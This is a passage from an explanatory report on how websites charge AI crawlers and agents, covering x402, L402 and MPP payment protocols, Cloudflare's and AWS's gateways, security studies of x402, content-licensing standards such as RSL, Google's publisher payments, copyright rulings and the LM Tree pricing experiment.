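Other protocols use the 402 code. The oldest is L402, which the Bitcoin software company Lightning Labs introduced in 2020 as LSAT. It runs on the Lightning network. Two Lightning users lock some bitcoin in a shared channel and then pay each other by exchanging signed updates, so the Bitcoin blockchain doesn't have to record each payment. A payment can pass through several channels to reach someone the buyer doesn't share a channel with.

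An L402 server answers the first request with code 402, an access token and a Lightning invoice. The invoice contains a hash of a secret number, and nobody can work out the number from the hash. When the agent pays, its wallet receives the secret. The agent then repeats its request with the token and the secret. The server can check that the secret matches the hash without using a facilitator or looking up the payment. It can also accept the same token for later requests, so one payment could buy an hour's access.

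An L402 buyer pays before asking for the page again, so the seller is safe but the buyer has to trust the seller to deliver. An x402 buyer sends only a signed authorisation, so a seller that delivers the page before settlement risks not being paid.

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain built for payments, published the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. Its clients also receive a 402 response, pay and retry the request. The main difference is the choice of payment methods. MPP's documentation lists stablecoins, cards and Bitcoin.

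| | L402 | Machine Payments Protocol | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rail | Bitcoin over Lightning | Stablecoins, cards or Bitcoin | Almost always USDC, mostly on Base and Solana |
| What identifies the buyer | An access token and proof of payment, with no name | Depends on the method: a card leads back to a bank's customer, but a crypto wallet may not | A wallet address, with no name |
| When the money moves | Before delivery | Depends on the method | Around the time of delivery, or later under the proposed deferred scheme |

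The wider choice helps buyers who have a card but no cryptocurrency. One-cent card payments still don't make sense, so sellers who take cards need to require larger purchases or combine small charges into one bill. Ling and colleagues report that x402 carried far more traffic than the Machine Payments Protocol in May 2026, when the Machine Payments Protocol was only two months old.

### What Cloudflare and Amazon add

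Site owners can run x402 on their own servers, but they have to install the software, set prices in code and connect to a facilitator. Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services (AWS) do this work in the networks that already deliver their customers' pages, so unpaid requests never reach the owner's server.

Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway lets sellers write rules about which requests cost money. According to VAR/LOG/CZ, a rule can depend on the page's address, the visitor's country or the crawler's name, among other things. A seller can charge everyone, or only verified bots so human readers don't pay. Prices range from a tenth of a cent to $100 per request and can be fixed or variable. For a variable price, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller's server reports the actual usage. Coinbase's facilitator settles the payments in USDC on Base. Cloudflare hasn't announced what it will charge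 for the service.

Cloudflare aims the gateway more at APIs, data and tools than at articles. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists early users including the search service Ceramic.ai, Stocktwits, which sells investor sentiment data, and API2PDF, which converts documents to PDF. API2PDF used to require registration and, after the first month, a card. More than half of potential customers dropped out as a result, according to a Cloudflare figure cited by VAR/LOG/CZ. When a request has no access key, API2PDF now responds with a 402 and a price. For content that a buyer fetches once and uses many times, Cloudflare recommends its Pay Per Use system instead.

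Under x402, an agent may not need an account with the seller, but access to Cloudflare's gateway is still limited. Cloudflare opened a waitlist in July 2026 and a closed beta on September 30 for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States. Sellers need a Cloudflare account more than 60 days old, a payment card on file and a domain that has used Cloudflare's network for at least 30 days. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a Cloudflare product manager who said the company planned to make the gateway widely available by early 2027. As of November 22, the closed beta was the latest news about the gateway on Cloudflare's blog.

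Amazon's version was generally available two weeks before Cloudflare opened its waitlist, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026). It works only for sites that use CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network, but AWS's *AI traffic monetization* describes it as available worldwide, at no charge beyond the normal price of AWS's web firewall.

The firewall recognises more than 650 types of AI bot and agent and sorts them into verified and unverified ones. A site owner can set a price for each group and for each part of the site, or choose to admit, block or just count the requests. AWS also has a test mode that runs the full payment process without real money. Payments go directly to the owner's wallet in USDC on Base or Solana. AWS takes no share, and its *Payment networks and settlement* states that Amazon is not a party to the payment. At launch,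 AWS described support for Stripe and the Machine Payments Protocol as "coming soon".

Both companies rely on Coinbase's facilitator, so an outage or flaw there could affect sellers on both networks. Ling and colleagues found that three facilitators, including Coinbase's, handled 71% of all x402 volume in May 2026.

### When payment and delivery come apart

A web request usually succeeds or fails in a fraction of a second, but a blockchain transfer can take longer, and for a short time the network may still reverse it. x402 has to coordinate the two, because if only one succeeds, either the seller delivers a page without being paid or the buyer pays and receives nothing.

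Wang and colleagues compare an x402 payment with a card payment. When a shop authorises a card, the bank sets the amount aside until the shop collects it. An x402 facilitator only checks that the wallet holds enough money at that moment. It reserves nothing, so the balance may be too low by the time the transfer reaches the ledger. A completed transfer is also final, with no bank to reverse it, so a refund depends on the seller.

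A seller can protect itself against reversed payments by waiting before it delivers the content. Blockchains record transfers in batches called blocks, and a network occasionally replaces its most recent blocks, which can undo a payment that looked complete. Li and colleagues prove that if a server waits until *k* blocks have confirmed the payment, the chance of an unpaid delivery is no higher than the chance that the network replaces *k* blocks. They model that chance as e^(−αk), where α depends on the blockchain, so each further block reduces the risk by the same factor. If one block cuts it to a tenth, three blocks cut it to a thousandth. The proof assumes that the facilitator reports honestly.

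Servers that deliver content before the payment is final are faster but less safe. In Li and colleagues' tests, the payment later failed in up to 5.18% of cases, even with an honest facilitator. A seller might reasonably accept that risk for a one-cent article to avoid the delay, but it would be reckless for an expensive dataset.

According to AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works*, Amazon's service checks the authorisation, fetches the page, settles the payment and only then sends the page to the buyer. If the site's server returns an error, AWS skips the settlement and the buyer pays nothing. If the payment goes through but the connection drops before the page arrives, the buyer can retry for up to 15 minutes without paying twice, provided its software attached an identifier to the payment. The identifier is optional, and without it the retry gets a new 402.

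### Five properties of a correct payment

Ling and colleagues set out five properties that an x402 system must keep:

- Payment integrity: if the seller delivers a page, the ledger must contain a confirmed transfer from that buyer to that seller.
- Value consistency: the transfer must be at least as large as the agreed price.
- Context binding: an authorisation must be good only for the page that the buyer meant to pay for.
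- Single use: the seller must honour an authorisation once, however many requests carry it.
- Execution conservation: if a request is costly to fulfil, the seller must not start work until the ledger has confirmed the payment or locked the money.

The basic design does not provide context binding. The seller's terms for the tide table include the page's address, but the message that the agent signs does not. The signature commits the buyer only to paying this seller one cent, so software on the seller's side has to match the payment to the page. The direct loss is small because the seller still receives the right amount, but two items at the same price may have different access rules or limits. In the Coinbase registry, 38% of the 868 hosts offered several resources at one price.

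Execution conservation matters much more for an AI service that uses computing power on each answer than for a stored page, which costs almost nothing to fetch. The `upto` scheme makes execution conservation hard to maintain because nobody knows the full price until the work is done.

These properties mostly protect the seller. A system could satisfy all five and still charge a buyer without delivering the page. Li and colleagues use a stricter test that protects both sides, requiring that a buyer receive a page exactly as many times as it pays for it.

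### What the security studies found

Three research groups published security studies of x402 between May and July 2026. They tested different parts of the system, and all found serious failures.

Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's four official development kits, the ready-made code that sellers use to add x402 to a site. The kits cover the programming languages TypeScript, Python, Java and Go, and none reliably tied a payment to the page it was for. The researchers also checked nine official adapters, which connect x402 to common web software, and found one that could deliver some responses without collecting the payment. In tests of Thirdweb's live AI service, which uses the `upto` scheme, most of the work delivered under hostile conditions went unpaid.

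Wang and colleagues wrote eight rules that a facilitator should follow, four about accepting only valid payments and four about settling them safely. They then built a tool that submitted test payments from outside and checked the responses and the ledger. They tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and all eight rules were broken at least once. The researchers counted 49 violations, which amounted to 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The most common ones let someone obtain goods without paying or run up network fees at the facilitator's expense. Flaws that allowed outright theft were rarer, but some of the busiest facilitators had them.

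Li and colleagues audited three open-source development kits and four live services and found 11 vulnerabilities. They also sent more than 25,000 payment requests through their own test systems. Some of the failures came from ordinary web infrastructure rather than the blockchain. For example, many sites use a cache, which stores copies of pages to deliver them faster. If a seller doesn't mark a paid page as private, the cache can give the stored copy to the next visitor for free.

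The studies show that these failures are possible and widespread, but not how often anyone has exploited them. Their tests were designed to cause failures, so a high failure rate doesn't measure losses in normal trade. The public ledger doesn't show those losses either, because it records payments but not deliveries. Ling and colleagues found a settlement failure rate of only about 0.02% and no duplicate payments on the ledger, but the ledger would look the same if a seller had delivered two pages for one payment. To detect this, sellers would have to compare their delivery logs with the payments they received. Developers have reported duplicate deliveries in live systems, including one incident in which four requests received the same proof of payment.

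Most of the proposed fixes are conventional. Ling and colleagues would add a fingerprint of the whole request to the message the buyer signs, so the authorisation can't be used for any other page. This would fix the problem for every seller at once, but it requires changing the protocol. Li and colleagues recommend that a server record each payment with the page it bought before releasing anything, and reject the payment if it appears again. They also recommend settling in two phases and telling caches not to store paid pages. Sellers can adopt these measures without waiting for a new version of x402.

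The facilitators that Wang and colleagues contacted, including Coinbase, acknowledged the problems and adopted mitigations. For payments on Solana, x402's developers added a check that keeps a record of recent payments for 120 seconds to catch repeats. Ling and colleagues consider this a partial fix.

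## What does the buyer get: a page, a use or a licence?

An AI company may pay a website to deliver a page, or for permission to use the text in stated ways, such as quoting it in answers or training a model on it. Or it may give the publisher a share of the value whenever the text contributes to an answer. Pay Per Crawl and x402 charge for delivery, and neither payment determines what the buyer may do with the page afterwards.

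Suppose a newspaper publishes a report on a harbour closure and a page of ferry fares. An AI search company fetches the report once, keeps a copy and cites it in a thousand answers. It fetches the fares page a thousand times to see whether the fares have changed, and never cites it. At an invented price of one cent, the newspaper earns:

| | Harbour report | Ferry fares |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fetches | 1 | 1,000 |
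| Number of citations | 1,000 | 0 |
| Income at 1 cent per fetch | $0.01 | $10 |
| Income at 1 cent per citation | $10 | $0 |

The total is about $10 either way, but with a charge per fetch, the company also pays for the page that no answer cited. Permission to use a page is separate from both prices. If the newspaper allows search indexing but not AI answers, the company breaks the newspaper's terms each of the thousand times it uses the harbour report in an answer, even though it paid for the fetch.

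Conroy makes the same comparison in *Making AI search smarter* to explain why Cloudflare began moving from Pay Per Crawl towards Pay Per Use in July 2026. The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, had argued for payment per use a year earlier. In AdExchanger's *Behind the IAB Tech Lab's new initiative to deal with AI scraping*, the Tech Lab's chief executive, Anthony Katsur, likens payment per use to the money publishers already earn from each visit. With a charge per crawl, the publisher earns the same amount no matter how many people read the resulting answers.

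Charging per fetch has one big advantage for publishers, who can match each charge to a request in their own logs. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) takes this point from a guide to AI payments that Prebid, an organisation behind widely used advertising software, published in November 2026. Uses happen on the AI company's systems, where the publisher has no logs. Payment per use also shifts the risk of useless pages from the AI company, which would have paid to fetch them, to the publisher, which serves them without being paid.

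### Terms that software can read

A publisher who wants to sell permission has to state the terms somewhere. A contract can do this for one buyer, but a crawler that visits millions of sites needs terms that software can read. Five systems offer some version of this:

| System | What a site owner can express | Who enforces it | Receipt tied to a buyer and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | Permitted uses, types of user, countries, payment and reporting duties | Nobody by default; optionally the site and a licence server | A licence token, but no standard receipt for each delivery |
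| IETF AI preferences | Whether automated systems may use content for purposes such as search or training | Nobody | No |
| Cloudflare's content signals | Permitted purposes and how far the use may go | Nobody directly, but Cloudflare can penalise a bot | No |
| Permission manifests | What an agent may click or submit, and how often | The agent itself; a site can block agents that disobey | No |
| terms.txt | Access, use and price for each path and purpose | The site's own server, before delivery | Yes, for the purpose the buyer declares |

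RSL has the richest vocabulary for licences. RSL Collective's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) lists editors from publishers and web companies, including Condé Nast, Yahoo and Fastly. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt with the address of a licence file. For the newspaper's reports, the main part of the file could be:

```
<content url="/reports/" server="https://licences.example">
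  <license>
    <permits type="usage">search ai-input</permits>
    <payment type="use">
      <amount currency="USD">0.01</amount>
    </payment>
  </license>
</content>
```

Here `ai-input` means giving the text to a model so that it can answer a question. Training is a separate use, `ai-train`, which this licence excludes because the file doesn't list it. The payment type `use` means the owner charges each time the content contributes to an AI answer. The owner could instead charge for each crawl or each use in training, sell a subscription, or ask only for a credit and a link. If one rule permits a use and another at the same level prohibits it, the prohibition applies.

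Crawlers can ignore this file, just as they can ignore robots.txt. An owner who wants to enforce the terms can name a licence server, as the example does. The crawler's operator registers there, sends the terms it accepts and receives a token. The crawler attaches the token to its requests, and the website can ask the licence server whether the token covers the page. If the token doesn't, the site refuses the request.

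Unlike Pay Per Crawl's receipt, the token ties a known buyer to particular pages and permitted uses. It proves that the buyer has permission, but not which pages the buyer fetched or what it did with them. The specification leaves billing to whoever runs the licence server. RSL also lets publishers encrypt files and release the key only to token holders, but once a buyer decrypts a file, it has an ordinary copy.

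The supporters featured on the RSL Collective's website are mostly publishers, online platforms and delivery networks such as Cloudflare and Akamai. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them. Publishers can post RSL terms without those companies' agreement, but they can't sell a licence until a buyer accepts one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on a narrower standard. Its AI Preferences working group is drafting a common vocabulary for stating how automated systems may use content, and a way to attach those preferences to robots.txt and a page's HTTP headers. Chowdhury notes that the group's charter excludes enforcement and authentication. Owners will be able to refuse AI training in a form every crawler can recognise, but the standard won't let them set a price or find out which crawlers complied.

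Cloudflare's content signals also go in robots.txt, where they state a site's preferences. A newer signal sets one of three levels of use: immediate, reference or full. Cloudflare can revoke a bot's Verified status for abuse, and bots that reproduce content in full can't hold that status.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json`, which sets out what agents may do on a site's pages. A site could let agents click "Post" up to ten times an hour, or require a person's confirmation before an agent follows a link. The file can also point agents to an API, so they don't have to work through the site's buttons and forms. Compliance is voluntary, as with robots.txt, but Marro and colleagues expect many agents to comply, which would let sites concentrate on blocking the rest. The file doesn't set a price, but a site could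 use it alongside Pay Per Crawl. It will probably appeal less to sites that depend on advertising, since they need human visitors.

Only terms.txt, Chowdhury's proposal, produces a receipt for each delivery. His example file lets search crawlers read a site's articles for free, charges training crawlers a fifth of a cent per request and keeps them out of the premium section. When the server delivers a page, it signs a receipt listing the operator's name, the declared purpose, the page, the version of the terms and the time. It then adds the receipt to a log where each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one. If the owner later changed an old receipt, the fingerprints would no longer match.

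The receipt proves what the site delivered and what the buyer declared, but not how the buyer then used the content. An operator that promised to only refer to an article but reproduced it in full would leave visible evidence, and the signed promise would make the breach hard to deny. Training leaves much less evidence, so Chowdhury relies on contracts to cover it. His proposal is still a prototype of about 600 lines of code.

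### Contracts, licensing APIs and marketplaces

Direct deals mostly go to the largest publishing groups, according to the Prebid guide. A contract can combine a feed of articles, permission to use them and a usage-based fee, which the publisher doesn't have to share with an intermediary.

A contract can define precisely what the buyer gets, as Google's agreements do. In *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson writes that Google pays more than 5,500 European publications to display their content in Search, including in AI features. A separate pilot with more than 200 publications pays for additional rights and special methods of delivery. Google also buys access to creative and educational material that isn't public. Delivery is a large part of what it pays for in that case, because a crawler couldn't get the material for free.

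Early contracts often left publishers unsure what they had sold. David Buttle, who was heavily involved in the Financial Times's agreement with OpenAI, told News Machines that the early deals weren't based on usage data. An AI company can measure which articles its systems fetch, how often and why, but the publisher had to agree a price without that information.

A licensing API gives the publisher more of this information. With the IAB Tech Lab's LLM Ingest API, the AI company sends a user's question to the publisher's system, which returns relevant content. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab launches content monetization protocols for AI working group* reports that the two sides can agree a rate in advance or set it by bidding. Digiday's *IAB Tech Lab unveils plans to bolster publisher monetization* describes a log that publishers can use to audit crawls and check invoices.

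The publisher receives the queries, so it can count them itself. But it can't see whether the model used the returned text, or whether the AI company kept a copy for later questions. The arrangement also reduces privacy, since publishers learn what users are asking unless the AI company rewrites the questions first.

Most publishers are too small to negotiate with every AI company, so marketplaces do it for them. Prebid's *What this task force is trying to solve* describes a marketplace as handling pricing, billing and relations with publishers, who have no direct relationship with the buyers.

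Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set the licence terms, and AI developers license content for particular kinds of grounding, which means giving a model source text to base its answer on. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) promises publishers payment for "delivered value" and reports on usage, but doesn't explain how Microsoft measures that value. Microsoft designed the marketplace with publishers such as The Associated Press and Condé Nast, tested it in its own assistant, Copilot, and then began to bring in other buyers, including Yahoo. Microsoft both runs the market and buys in it, so publishers have good reason to want an outside check on its figures.

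### Cloudflare's trials with Ceramic.ai and You.com

Cloudflare's Pay Per Use grew out of trials with two AI search companies, which bought different things. Ceramic.ai pays publishers who opt in whenever their content appears in its search results, even if the AI system that receives those results ignores the page. An appearance is easier to define than a page's value to an answer. Ceramic also reports the top queries that led to a publisher's content, the page and snippet it showed, and the average position in the results.

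In the You.com trial, agents pay on demand for a particular piece of premium content. Despite the name Pay Per Use, this is closer to buying access, because Cloudflare's description doesn't tie the payment to what the agent then does with the content.

PPC Land points out that Cloudflare announced both trials without prices, and that Cloudflare's own role had changed. Under Pay Per Use, AI companies bring their own payment models, and publishers decide whether to join instead of setting a price. Ceramic also counts the uses. A publisher can run a few searches to see whether its pages appear, but it can't work out the total from its own logs.

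### Google's pilot payments

Google's "AI contribution pilot" pays publishers whose content helps to produce answers in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has avoided the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI and others signed with news publishers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google pays only when it judges the contribution significant, so a page can appear in an answer and earn nothing. Publishers see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, but not how Google calculated it.

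The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* revealed the approximate size of the pilot. The payments vary enormously. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, summarises what participants told reporters:

- Several small and midsize publishers received about 0.1% of their advertising revenue.
- Some smaller sites earned less than $1,000 over several months.
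- One publisher received between $50,000 and $60,000.
- One early participant is on course for more than $1 million a year.

Subjects with keen audiences and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more. This fits payment by value, since an answer depends more on a page that has few substitutes. But a handful of accounts isn't enough to confirm that Google's formula works this way.

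Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes reports on how often a site appears in AI search features. Publishers can compare these figures with their payments, and if appearances doubled while payments fell, they could ask why. But both figures come from Google, and an appearance doesn't necessarily mean the site made a significant contribution.

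Davies and Guaglione report that critics see the pilot more as legal cover than as meaningful pay. A small payment may look like consent, but consent means little if a publisher would lose search visitors by refusing. Publishers who can refuse without that risk are in a much better position to ask for more money. Britain's competition regulator has required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features without losing ordinary search visibility. Abu-Fadel notes that the European Commission is investigating both compensation and publishers' ability to refuse.

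### Paying to know when a page has changed

An AI company can also pay for information that spares it unnecessary fetches. In the ferry example, the search company fetched the fares page a thousand times to look for changes. If the fares changed ten times and the newspaper announced each change, ten fetches would have been enough. At a cent per fetch, the newspaper's income from that page would fall from $10 to 10 cents. If the newspaper were paid per citation instead, it would lose no income, and its server would answer 990 fewer requests.

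These freshness signals fit much better with payment per use than with Pay Per Crawl. A publisher who charges by the fetch has a reason not to report that a page is unchanged, or even to announce changes that didn't happen. A separate fee for the signal, like the one OpenAI reportedly pays, could make up for the lost fetch revenue.

Cloudflare began a research programme on freshness in July 2026. It combines update information that site owners choose to share with Cloudflare's own data on human and bot traffic, which should make false reports of updates easier to spot. The programme covers only search, and Cloudflare doesn't pass on the content itself. Conroy lists lower server costs and better visibility as the benefits to site owners, and doesn't mention any payment to them for the signals.

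### Who counts the uses?

Buyers do most of the counting in payment per use, and they save money if the count is low. Publishers are trying to agree on what an honest count should contain. The SPUR Coalition, short for Standards for Publisher Usage Rights, published a draft Content Telemetry Standard in 2026. Press Gazette's *SPUR publishes common language for tracking AI use of publisher content* describes five stages that an AI company would report as they happen. The last three separate uses that a single total would mix together:

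- Citing: an AI answer refers explicitly to the content.
- Display: a user actually sees the reference or the content.
- Engagement: the user clicks, copies, shares or tells an agent to act.

An AI service could cite a page a thousand times but display the citation to people far less often, if the sources are behind a button or an agent reads the answer without showing it to anyone. A contract that pays "per use" has to specify whether a use is a citation or a display.

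SPUR requires compliant companies to send each event in real time to an address the publisher chooses. A publisher can make these reports a condition of an RSL licence, and under RSL's rules a crawler that can't provide them must treat the use as unlicensed. SPUR's standard was still unfinished after its public consultation closed in July. ima.press' *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards* reports that the coalition had almost 60 members and had strengthened the draft's privacy protections in response to comments.

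Even detailed reports come from the AI company, so they may omit some events. A publisher could test them by asking an AI system 200 questions and checking whether the reports include every answer that cites its pages. If a third were missing, the publisher would have strong grounds for an audit. But the test finds only visible citations. A model can draw on an article without naming it, and the publisher would need access to the company's internal records to count those uses.

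### Access and copyright are different questions

Paying for a page doesn't by itself give the buyer a right to copy it, and some copying needs no payment. US copyright doesn't protect facts, so a buyer of the one-cent tide table could republish the times of high water unless it had agreed to terms that forbid this. A news article can be free to read while copyright still restricts what readers do with it.

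A gateway controls access regardless of copyright, so it can charge for a text whose copyright has expired or for copying that the law allows a researcher to do. Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief Nov 2025* (2025) warns that pay-to-crawl systems could obstruct legitimate uses of protected content.

A licence is worth paying for only if the use would otherwise need permission. If the law lets a company train on any page it has obtained lawfully, the company may pay for delivery but has little reason to buy a training licence. If it can also lawfully get the same text elsewhere for free, it has little reason to pay for delivery either.

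In the United States, the question is usually whether copying counts as fair use, which depends partly on its purpose and on the harm to the market for the original. Federal trial courts reached different results on AI training in 2025:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge rejected fair use for a company that had copied summaries from a legal database to build a competing research tool.
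- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. Keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm. The judge suggested that better evidence could defeat fair use in other cases.

*Bartz* matters most for a seller of pages because, under that judge's reasoning, a company that has paid once for a lawful copy may not need to pay again to train on it, unless it accepted terms that forbid training. That reasoning is weaker for an AI answer that summarises a new article, because the answer can replace a visit to it. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, makes this kind of claim in its lawsuit over Google's AI Overviews, and Google disputes it.

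EU law gives machine-readable terms a more definite role. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't override.

Two German rulings from late 2025 show limits on both rights holders and AI developers. A Hamburg appeal court held that a ban written in ordinary language on a photo agency's website in 2021 was not machine-readable, so it did not bar the non-profit LAION from copying a photograph for a dataset. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that the mining exception did not cover the copies of song lyrics that its models had memorised.

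A European publisher can use a file such as RSL's to reserve rights that it might otherwise lose. US copyright law has no equivalent opt-out. An American publisher who relies on the file's terms would probably have to show that the crawler's operator agreed to them. That is much easier if the operator registered for a token or paid under those terms than if its crawler ignored the file.

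## How should a publisher set the price?

A publisher learns little about what a page is worth from whether a crawler pays for it. If a crawler pays two cents, the page was worth at least two cents to the crawler's operator, but it may have been worth a dollar. If the crawler refuses, the operator may have valued the page at one cent, or may refuse to pay any publisher. Some gateways let buyers state the most they will pay, but buyers who expect publishers to raise prices to that limit have a reason to understate it.

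Suppose a newspaper offers three pages to an AI company and doesn't know what each is worth to the company. With invented values, the newspaper's income in cents would be:

| Page | Worth to the buyer | Flat price of 1 | Flat price of 6 | Flat price of 10 | A price for each page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry fares | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harbour report | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Port safety investigation | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
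| Total | 17 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 17 |

The best flat price is 6 cents, which brings in 12 of the possible 17 cents. At that price the newspaper undercharges for the investigation by 4 cents and loses the sale of the ferry fares, which would have cost almost nothing to deliver.

Publishers can do better by grouping their pages and pricing each group differently. Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* says an investigation ought to have a different price from a page of football scores. The simplest scheme charges one price for some pages and makes the rest free. Cloudflare's *Advanced configuration* suggests leaving home and category pages free so that crawlers can find the paid articles. TollBit goes further, with separate prices for each section. But editors designed those sections for readers, and a crawler's operator may care about something else, such as whether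 a review contains measurements.

### The LM Tree

Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, propose software that finds the groups itself. Their LM Tree starts from a publisher's broad categories and works through each one as follows:

1. The software offers articles at several prices spaced by a constant ratio, such as 2, 6 and 18 cents. It multiplies each price by the share of offers that buyers accept. If 80% accept 2 cents, 40% accept 6 cents and 10% accept 18 cents, the average income per offer is 1.6, 2.4 and 1.8 cents, so 6 cents is the best price so far.
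2. It collects the articles that sold at the higher prices and those that sold at the lower ones. The second pile also contains some valuable articles, since a buyer who would pay 18 cents will happily pay 2.
3. A language model reads samples from both piles and proposes a feature that separates them. The preferred kind is something that an article either mentions or doesn't. Failing that, the model proposes a numerical threshold.
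4. A language model checks every article in the category for the feature, and the software splits the category in two.
5. The software runs new price trials in each half, centred on the best price from step 1. It keeps the split only if the two halves end up with different best prices.
6. It repeats the process inside each half until it finds no useful split or reaches a set depth.

The language model does all its processing in advance, so when a crawler requests an article, the site only has to look up the price of the article's group.

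### The HardwareLuxx experiment

Archer and colleagues tested the LM Tree on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology publisher that doesn't yet charge crawlers, so they had to simulate the buyers. They counted how often AI crawlers had fetched each article over 30 days and assumed the article was worth $0.004 per fetch. The median article was fetched five times, which made it worth $0.02, and the most popular one was worth $1.11.

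Each article then received nine simulated queries, for a total of 80,451, and a buyer paid if the price was no higher than the article's value, plus or minus a small random amount. The pricing software had access to the text and whether the article was news or a review, but not to the view counts. The researchers trained it on 7,210 articles and applied the resulting prices unchanged to the other 1,729.

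| Pricing | Prices learned | Revenue on the test articles |
|---|---|---|
| One price | 5.5 cents | $160 |
| Two categories | News 2.8 cents, reviews 26.3 cents | $179 |
| Publisher's eight segments | All news 2.8 cents, hardware reviews 26.3 cents, other reviews 3.0 to 4.5 cents | $189 |
| LM Tree | News 1.9 or 2.3 cents, reviews 8.1 or 14.8 cents | $264 |

The LM Tree earned 65% more than the flat price and 40% more than pricing by the publisher's own segments. It charged more for reviews that mention high-end graphics chips and for news about products worth at least $1,000. Revenue could still have been much higher. If every buyer had paid exactly what each article was worth, the test articles would have earned about $550, assuming they had average view counts.

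The prices in the table cast some doubt on how much of the gain came from the language model. When a seller splits a group in two, the best single price for the whole group normally lies between the best prices for the halves. Here, both review prices are far below the 26.3 cents that the two-category scheme charged for reviews, and both news prices are below the 2.8 cents it charged for news, so the two-category prices were probably too high.

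The LM Tree had a better chance of finding good prices because every split gives it another round of price trials. Based on the shares that Archer and colleagues report, about 84% of reviews and 90% of news items ended up in the cheaper groups, so for most queries the tree was effectively two-category pricing at 8.1 and 1.9 cents. A fairer comparison would also give the two categories a second round of trials. Until someone runs that comparison, a publisher with two obvious kinds of page should probably search harder for two good prices before adding a language model.

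A publisher comparing two prices needs to make roughly 400 offers at each to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 60% acceptance. Testing six prices in each of four groups would take nearly 10,000 offers, and a small site may not get that many requests from crawlers willing to pay.

### What real buyers might do

The dollar figures in the experiment depend on the $0.004 multiplier and are not a forecast. Archer and colleagues chose that multiplier so that the median article would be worth two cents, a price they considered plausible for this market. Halving it would roughly halve the revenue but leave the percentage gains about the same.

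The percentages depend on a bigger assumption, that crawlers would pay more per fetch for the pages they fetch more often. Archer and colleagues argue that crawlers use their limited requests on the content they find most useful. But the fetches were free, and a crawler may return to a page because many other pages link to it or because its software checks for changes too often. Even if the visits reflect value, a page with 100 fetches may be worth the same per fetch as a page with five and just be needed more often. One flat price would then suit both pages, and the LM Tree would find no difference in value between them.

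Archer and colleagues' second defence is that the experiment only needs values with a realistic pattern. The values should vary somewhat between categories and much more within them, and software should be able to partly predict this variation from the text. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether the method can find such a pattern, though only real sales can show whether the pattern exists.

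Real buyers would also keep copies. The simulation treats the nine queries for an article as nine separate chances to sell it at full value. If one company sent all nine and kept the page after the first purchase, the LM Tree's $264 would fall to about $29. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, told Davies in *Media Briefing* that pay-per-crawl would lead AI companies to "crawl far less".

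The buyers are also few and large. Of the requests that HardwareLuxx recorded from five AI crawlers, Huawei's PetalBot made 67% and OpenAI's two crawlers made 30%. A simulated buyer accepts any price up to the page's value, but a company that makes two-thirds of the requests can push the price down by refusing to pay it. Suppose Huawei values a set of reviews at 10 cents each and refuses to pay 8. The software would lower its estimate of the reviews' value and cut the price, perhaps to 4 cents, and Huawei would save money on every later purchase. A publisher facing such a buyer needs a minimum price or a negotiated contract.

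An AI company may also refuse to pay for crawling at all. Raptive supports Cloudflare's model, but another of its executives, Marc McCollum, said in Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block* that it was not obvious AI companies would be willing to pay.

### Substitutes limit the price

A buyer won't knowingly pay more for a page, however valuable, than it would cost to get the same information elsewhere. One alternative is a scraping service that bypasses the gateway. TollBit (2026) reports that advanced services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents a page. The LM Tree's review prices, 8.1 and 14.8 cents, are several times that. Scraping is less reliable than paid access and carries legal risk, so a publisher can charge somewhat more than a scraper, but charging six times as much would be hard to defend.

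An AI company can also use a rival's page instead. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, says in Twipe's *Sign or Sue?* (2025) that an article is very replaceable if he can find the same one in five or ten places. Each of those sites can deliver another copy for almost nothing, so each has a reason to undercut the others. EMARKETER's *Usage-based deals could reshape AI content monetization models* warns of a price war if AI companies favour the cheapest sources.

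The LM Tree's most profitable rule sets the highest price for articles on high-end graphics cards, but many sites review those cards, so these articles may also have the most substitutes. The simulation couldn't account for substitutes because it based an article's value only on that article's views. In a live market, the price would fall as buyers refused to pay it. HardwareLuxx's own measurements of an obscure power supply might then be worth more than its review of a famous chip, provided someone needs them.

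### Asking prices and advertising income

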